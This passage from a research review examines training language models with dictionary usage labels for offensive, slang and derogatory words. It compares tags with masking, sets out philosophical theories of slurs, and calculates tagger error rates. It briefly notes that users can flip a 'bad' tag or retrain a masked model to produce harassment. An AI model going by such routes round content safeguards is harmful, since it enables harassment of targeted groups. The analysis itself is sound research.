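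The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that this only requires noticing unfamiliar tokens. Toxic text is harder to recognise because it consists largely of ordinary words used in a hostile way. However, their filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a model might recognise a masked slur as a forbidden word but fail to distinguish an insult from a reclaimed use.

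### The objection to tags

Wang and colleagues raise a serious objection to training with "good" and "bad" tags. A tagged model still learns to write the bad text, so anyone who can change the tag can make the model produce it. Nobody can prevent this with an open-weight model, because the person running it controls its entire input.

They are right about how tags work, and Prabhumoye and colleagues gave the same warning about their own toxic tag. But the SLUNG experiments included no tagged model for comparison and no attempts to break the safeguards, which the researchers leave to future work. Masking may not be very secure either. When Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical text, the masked model caught up with an unfiltered model after seeing only about a quarter as much text as the model trained with placeholders needed. A determined person could presumably retrain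 a masked model to use slurs in the same way.

Users also sometimes have good reason to ask a model for offensive language. A novelist may need a bigoted sheriff to talk like one. A translator working on a witness statement has to render the insult the witness reported, and a lexicographer has to print an offensive headword. A model that avoids slurs, as the masked model avoided Roshni Rahman's name, would do all three jobs badly, and in the witness statement the omission would misrepresent the evidence. A tagged model can stay polite by default and still produce offensive language when asked.

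The objection hardly applies to most dictionary labels, because nobody is harmed if a user persuades a model to write *fain* or *breadbasket*. The choice between tags and masking matters mainly for slurs and other strong insults, where a developer has to weigh the ability to write the sheriff's dialogue against the risk that users will generate harassment with it.

Tags might also improve default behaviour more than the objection implies. Inoculation prompting fine-tunes a model on bad examples together with an instruction that asks for them, in the hope that the model will associate the bad behaviour with the instruction and drop it when the instruction is absent. In one experiment, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) used 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, selected for being both persuasive and toxic, and told the model during training to write a mean or harassing reply. Instructions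 about harassment worked better than unrelated ones such as "Answer in English".

That last result differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that random strings worked as well as real web addresses. This is probably because inoculation starts with a model that already understands English, so the model can use the instruction's meaning from the start. If so, labels such as *offensive* should work better than arbitrary symbols, at least late in training. This does not answer the objection, because a user can still give the instruction.

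### Recognising abuse and knowing a connotation

Apart from the test with invented authors, these studies measure understanding mainly by whether a model can tell toxic text from harmless text. A usage label records something else, a word's connotation, meaning the attitudes and associations it has beyond the thing it refers to. Consider two invented sentences:

> The Eskimo family next door brought us soup when we were ill.

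> People like you should never have been allowed to vote.

The first is friendly but contains *Eskimo*, Dictionary.com's example of unintended offence. The second is hostile but contains no word that a dictionary would label. A perfect detector of hostility would pass the first and flag the second without any knowledge of usage labels. The questions about invented authors don't test that knowledge either, because they were about facts such as an author's genre, and a name like Roshni Rahman has no label to learn.

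None of the studies here measures knowledge of connotation, so even the encouraging results leave the central claim of the dictionary proposal untested. A related paper, *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), suggests how to test it. It uses words in English, Hebrew and Russian that have both a literal and an informal sense. Each word appears in both kinds of sentence, so a model has to work out the register from context and cannot succeed by memorising a list of slang.

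The experiments would need to test production as well as comprehension, because a model can evidently be good at understanding a kind of vocabulary and still use it differently from people. In *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025), GPT-4o did well on many slang tasks, but the slang it produced differed in structure from the human slang recorded in dictionaries.

A fairer test of the proposal would ask a model what each labelled word refers to, whether a stranger might take offence at it, and whether it sounds current. The researchers would compare the answers with lexicographers' labels and also count how often the model uses the words unprompted. They would have to keep the tested words' dictionary entries out of the training text, or the model could repeat the labels from memory.

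## Theory and calculation: what a label should attach to and what errors cost

An *offensive* tag on *limey* could apply to one sense of the word, the whole word, certain writers or single sentences. Philosophers of language disagree about why slurs offend, and their theories suggest different places to attach the tag. None of them was writing about training data, so any placement based on their theories is an inference.

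### Offence as part of the meaning

Dictionaries mostly label senses, which is the right choice if offence is part of a word's meaning. Hedger argues in *Meaning and Racial Slurs* that it is. He treats contempt as part of a word's meaning if the word expresses it in every context. A mother-in-law who despises philosophers can sneer "He's a philosopher", but the word expresses no contempt when anyone else uses it. A slur expresses contempt in any tone of voice. Hedger concludes that slurs display an attitude and describe nothing.

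If Hedger is right, a program only has to work out which sense of *frog* a sentence uses. But he sets aside reclaimed uses, which have the same sense as the insult, so a label on the sense would be wrong for all of them.

*The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (Stojnić and Lepore, 2025) raises a more general objection to treating contempt as part of a slur's meaning. To avoid printing real slurs, the paper uses *mudblood*, the insult in the Harry Potter books for wizards born to non-magical parents. "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods!" is still offensive, but it isn't a contradiction. "John stopped smoking, but he never used to smoke" is one, because the second half denies part of what *stopped* conveys. Words that express feelings are also hard to take back, since it sounds incoherent to curse "that goddamned dog" and then cheerfully say you are pleased with it. If contempt were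 part of the meaning of *mudblood*, it should be just as hard to deny.

They also complain that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines almost every slur in the same way, by naming the group and adding that the word is offensive. Two slurs for the same group then look like synonyms, although people hear large differences between them. Tags copied from such entries would also omit those differences.

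### Offence as part of a word's history

Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, agrees that meaning is not the source of the offence. She thinks the offence comes from the word's history. Typically, outsiders gave the name to a group they were oppressing, and people who approve of that oppression have kept using the name.

Part of Antony's evidence is that people can use a slur without knowing that it is one. She grew up saying *gyp* for "cheat", would have spelled it with a *j*, and had no idea that it referred to the Romani. At a summer camp where she worked, angry white eight-year-olds shouted the slur for Black people at her, although she is white. They apparently thought it was a general insult.

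Her account suggests labelling the whole word. This would help with *gyp*, whose definition, "to cheat", mentions no ethnic group, so a program searching for insults to groups could easily miss it. It would also fit words whose standing changes while their meaning stays the same. Antony cites a 1968 poll in which more than two-thirds of Black Americans still preferred *Negro*, but by 1974 a majority preferred *Black*.

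But a label on the whole word is too broad for *frog*, because it would also cover the amphibian. Antony also says reclaimed uses need separate treatment, so her account doesn't solve that problem either.

### Whose word it is

Nunberg explains slurs by who uses them. He starts with harmless cases, such as a university dean who warned that junior scholars who neglect research "ain't gonna get tenure". *Ain't* means the same as *isn't*, but by borrowing it from people who talk that way, the dean implied that his point was obvious to anyone with common sense. Nunberg calls this ventriloquism. Similarly, a speaker who chooses a slur over the usual name for a group is siding with the people whose word it is.

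On this view, *derogatory* is the same kind of label as *archaic*. Speakers can't use *alas* well without knowing that it is old, but its age is not part of its meaning. Nunberg calls such labels metadata, and his is the closest of these accounts to conditional training.

The tag would then have to record who is speaking and in what setting. Nunberg's example is *spade*, which hipsters and hippies used for Black people in the 1950s and 1960s. The novelist Ken Kesey called it a "term of endearment". Many Black people found it condescending, and current dictionaries label it offensive or disparaging. A tag that records only one judgement would omit either the speakers' intent or the hearers' reaction.

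According to Nunberg, most uses of slurs are between members of the group that owns the word, out of earshot of the people it describes. This supports the suspicion that a model can't learn who takes offence just from forums where people use the slur.

Stojnić and Lepore object that speakers can normally cancel what they merely imply, while nobody can cancel a slur's offensiveness. Nunberg plausibly replies that this kind of implication is always hard to cancel. For example, someone who says "Alas, the Warriors lost" still sounds ironic even after adding that they are deeply despondent. Quotation is harder for him to explain, because a newsreader who quotes a slur isn't siding with anyone, yet the quotation can still upset people. A developer also has a practical problem, because web text often gives no hint of who wrote it.

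### Banned words and offensive spellings

Anderson and Lepore (2011) argue in *Slurring Words* that slurs are prohibited words and offend people because using them breaks the prohibition. The best evidence for this view is that a slur offends even in quotation marks. Denying that someone is a *mudblood* is offensive too, because the banned word appears in both cases. Broadcasters therefore often say "the N-word" even when they are only reporting what someone else said.

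Anderson and Lepore say that members of the targeted group have an "escape clause" from the ban on a slur, much as trade sanctions exempt medical supplies. When enough people use the exemption, the ban can fade. Anderson and Lepore say *limey* lost its force this way, which may be why dictionaries disagree about it. Their account suggests tagging every occurrence of a banned word, including in quotations, unless the writer is exempt.

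It is unclear why anyone would ban a word that did not already hurt people. Anderson and Lepore accept that a word's tainted history can lead to a ban, but then the history seems to explain the offence. Antony keeps the history from their theory and drops the prohibition.

Lepore has since changed his mind too. He and Stojnić now argue that offence attaches to a word's spoken or written forms, which they call articulations. In one of their cases, an instructor explained in class that Mandarin speakers often use a certain word for "that" as a filler, and then said it. The word sounds like the slur for Black people, and there was an outcry, although the instructor had said in advance which word was coming and had neither used a slur nor broken a ban on one. Conversely, the same word can offend in one written form but not in another. Chinese writers could write the names of certain peoples with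 a character containing the element for "beast", which made the names insulting on paper but not in speech.

For a language model, this would mean labelling strings of letters. That is convenient, since the model's input contains nothing else, and two spellings of the same slur could have different labels. But Antony points out that insiders and outsiders can pronounce a reclaimed slur identically and get very different reactions. She also retells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who lit his pipe while leaving a New York subway station. A policeman told him that if he let Morgenbesser do it, he would have to let everyone. Morgenbesser asked, "Who do you think you are, Kant?" The policeman misheard "Kant" as an obscenity and took him to the police station, where a colleague had to come and explain Kant's ethics. Antony thinks that an officer who realised which word it was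 might just have chuckled, which would mean that the sound alone can't be what offends.

The next table applies these ideas to four invented sentences, treating *limey* as if it were still a strong insult. The writer of the second sentence is British. A label attached to the spelling also covers the *limey* that describes a sauce, because the two words are spelled the same.

| Sentence | Label on the sense or word | Label for speaker and setting | Label on banned words | Label on the spelling |
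|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical limey, moaning about the weather again. | tag | tag | tag | tag |
| Calling all Brooklyn limeys: kettle's on at my place! | tag | no tag | no tag | tag |
| My grandfather hated it when the other sailors called him a limey. | tag | no tag | tag | tag |
| This sauce is too limey for me. | no tag | no tag | no tag | tag |

A developer doesn't need to know which theory is true. Much of the disagreement matches Oxford's distinction between *offensive*, which describes a word's effect, and *derogatory*, which describes the intent behind it. The two labels should be separate, because a developer can take the first from a dictionary but can judge the second only from the sentence and its context.

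### From Wiktionary to a sentence

The English Wiktionary is the easiest source of labels because anyone can download it. In *Tracing Semantic Variation in Slang*, Sun and Xu (2022) extracted its senses with Wiktextract, a program that turns Wiktionary's pages into structured data. They counted a sense as slang if it was tagged *slang*, *informal*, *vulgar* or *Cockney*. They found 810 words with at least one slang sense and with senses from both Britain and the United States. These words had 1,262 slang senses and 8,769 conventional ones, or about seven conventional senses for every slang one, so a slang label attached to the whole word rather than to a sense would often be wrong.

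A slang word's meaning can also depend on the country. *Beast* is often praise in American slang, while British speakers have used it for criminals. Sun and Xu tried to predict whether a new slang sense was American or British from the word's earlier senses. Their best method was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a program can't reliably fill in a missing region label.

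Sun and Xu took the slang for that test from *Green's Dictionary of Slang*, which gives dated quotations from different countries for each sense and so would be an excellent source for the age of a sense. But they had permission to use it only for research and could not share the full dataset, so a commercial developer would presumably need a licence.

*Explain the Flag* goes further by applying Wiktionary's information to running text. The researchers started with 11,310 English terms from Wiktionary's derogatory, offensive and vulgar categories and kept 3,904. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, did most of the English filtering and wrote the description of each term's meanings. Two legal experts checked a tenth of the English entries and were satisfied with more than 90% of them.

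To check a new text, a program reduces each word to its dictionary form and looks for matches in the vocabulary. A language model then uses the text and the term's description to decide which meaning the writer intended before judging whether the use is hateful. An early version tended to flag every occurrence of a listed term, and having the model decide the meaning first seemed to help. The model also flagged news headlines that quoted hateful language until the researchers instructed it not to.

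They tested the system on 600 English tweets that people had labelled. When Claude flagged a tweet because of a listed term, it was right 94% of the time, but these flags caught only 29% of the hateful tweets. Many hateful tweets contain no listed term, so this method could not have found them. Without the vocabulary, Claude found 76% of the hateful tweets, and adding the vocabulary raised this to 89% with almost no loss of precision. A smaller Llama model gained nothing overall in English. Still, Claude's result is some of the best evidence that dictionaries can give a capable model information it would otherwise miss.

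Reclaimed uses are the main problem here too. The researchers found that Wiktionary's entries on them are sometimes out of date, for example when trans people reclaim a slur, so the descriptions often presented such uses as derogatory. The researchers corrected some entries and told the model to be careful with reclaimed language.

Choosing between a slang sense and a literal one seems much easier. *A Universal Vibe?* used GPT-4o-mini to label uses of words such as *fire* and *sick* as slang or literal. It reports a precision of at least 0.92 in English, Hebrew and Russian, meaning at least 92% of the sentences the model labelled as slang were slang.

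The published checks are small. The English one had 50 sentences, half of them slang, and the model made one mistake, calling a literal use slang. The Hebrew one had 100 sentences, and going by its figures, the model made four mistakes of that kind and missed one slang use. The paper gives no separate figures for Russian. Even so, a program can probably pick the right sense most of the time, but judging what the writer was doing with it is harder.

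### The effect of mistakes

Suppose a training collection contains 1,000 occurrences of a slur, of which 200 are insults and 800 are harmless, such as quotations, discussions and friendly uses. A tagger marks the uses it classifies as insults, and the developer treats untagged text as the model's default style. If the tagger catches 90% of the insults and wrongly marks 5% of the harmless uses, 20 insults and 760 harmless uses stay untagged, so insults make up 2.6% of the untagged uses.

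The table compares this tagger with three alternatives. The 31% is HateBERT's false-alarm rate on harmless queer slang.

| Method | Insults left in default text | Harmless uses left in default text | Insults as a share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Catches 90%, 5% false alarms | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Catches 90%, 31% false alarms | 20 | 552 | 3.5% |
| Word list that tags every occurrence | 0 | 0 | none left |

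The last column follows from a short formula, where b is the share of insults before tagging, r is the share of insults the tagger catches and f is its false-alarm rate:

share of insults = b(1 − r) ÷ [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

All this assumes that the model fits the tagged data exactly, so its default output contains each kind of use as often as the untagged text does. It also assumes that software stops the model from writing the tag itself and then continuing with an insult.

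Real models generalise, which could make the result better or worse. If the 20 missed insults are a random selection, the model has seen 180 similar ones with a tag and may learn to avoid them all. If the tagger always misses sarcasm, the model will learn that sarcastic insults are normal.

False alarms hardly change the number of insults in the default text, but they remove harmless uses from it and make the *offensive* tag less meaningful. At a false-alarm rate of 31%, 248 of the 800 harmless uses leave the default output. If most of them come from one community, the model will treat that community's ordinary speech as unsuitable for general use. With 5% false alarms, 40 of the 220 tagged uses are harmless, or 18%. With 31%, 248 of 428 are harmless, or 58%, so the tag would appear on harmless sentences more often than on insults.

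A bare word list removes every insult from the default text, but it also removes all 800 harmless uses. Compared with the better tagger, it removes 20 more insults and 760 more harmless uses, so it is the better choice only if leaving one insult in the default text does more harm than losing 38 harmless uses. For the worst slurs, many developers would probably say that it does, since a user who asks about one can still get an answer if the software supplies the right tag.

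The balance is different for words with a common harmless sense. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 occurrences of *frog* are insults. The same tagger would catch nine of them and wrongly mark about 50 harmless uses, so about 85% of its tags would be wrong. The word list would remove all 1,000 occurrences, and the model would stop mentioning frogs. Compared with the tagger, the list would catch one more insult and remove about 940 more harmless uses.

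The share of insults in the source text also matters. In the Reddit comments that Kurrek and colleagues collected, 51% of the uses were derogatory. At that share, the better tagger would leave 51 insults among about 517 untagged uses, or 10%. A developer who used a lot of text from hostile forums would therefore need a more accurate tagger to get the same default output.

These figures suggest that different words need different treatment. A list may be good enough for a strong slur that has no harmless sense. For *frog* or *sick*, a program has to choose the sense. The checks in *A Universal Vibe?* imply false-alarm rates of about 4% in English and 8% in Hebrew for that task, so the 5% in the example is realistic. It is probably far too low for separating insults from reclaimed uses, because even human raters barely agree on those.

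### A tag with separate fields

One tag could hold several labels without reducing them to a single judgment. The following is only a sketch, and nobody appears to have trained a model on anything like it.

| Field | Possible values | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | formal, neutral, informal, not stated | the dictionary sense |
| Intent | insulting, friendly, quoting or discussing, unclear | the sentence and its surroundings |
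| Effect | likely to offend, disputed, unlikely to offend, not stated | the dictionary, for the word or sense |
| Date | year of the text and year of the dictionary data | the document and the dictionary |
| Agreement | most raters agree, raters are split, not checked | human raters, or a model that predicts their answers |

For the invitation to tea, the tag might look like this:

> (informal; friendly; disputed; text 2024, labels 2026; raters split) Calling all Brooklyn limeys: kettle's on at my place!

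The effect field holds today's label, and an old text could have a second label for the time it was written. After training, the developer would by default request neutral, current text that is unlikely to offend. Software for a novelist could instead use the labels for informal and insulting dialogue.

Excluding the dates, these fields allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 192 combinations, many of which would be rare. If each value were a separate token, the model could learn what *informal* does from every informal sentence, whatever the other fields contained. Leaving out some fields at random during training might teach it to work with an incomplete tag. Both ideas are guesses, and the fields could interfere with one another.

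Tag length is a smaller problem. Even if each field took only one token, five fields would make a 20-token sentence a quarter longer, so it would make sense to tag only sentences that contain a labelled word. Untagged sentences would then count as neutral. A cooldown on ordinary untagged text would partly undo this. For the strongest slurs, a developer could add loss masking.

Formality may be the field that a model needs least. *A Universal Vibe?* used a tool that separates a model's internal signals into simpler features to examine Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and looked for features that were active more often for slang than for literal uses of the same words. Nine features in one layer and ten in another ranked in the top 100 for each of English, Hebrew and Russian. When the slang and literal labels were shuffled, the three languages shared fewer than one feature per layer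 on average.

Adjusting the shared features made Gemma's writing more or less formal, even in six languages that the researchers had not used to find them. After a strong adjustment towards formality, the model continued "Yo, that party was..." with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people". After an adjustment towards informality, it continued with "LIT last night!" So Gemma has a usable representation of informality, apparently without having been trained on usage labels, and a developer might control formality this way without tags. The experiment did not test offence, where labels are more likely to add information that is missing from the text.
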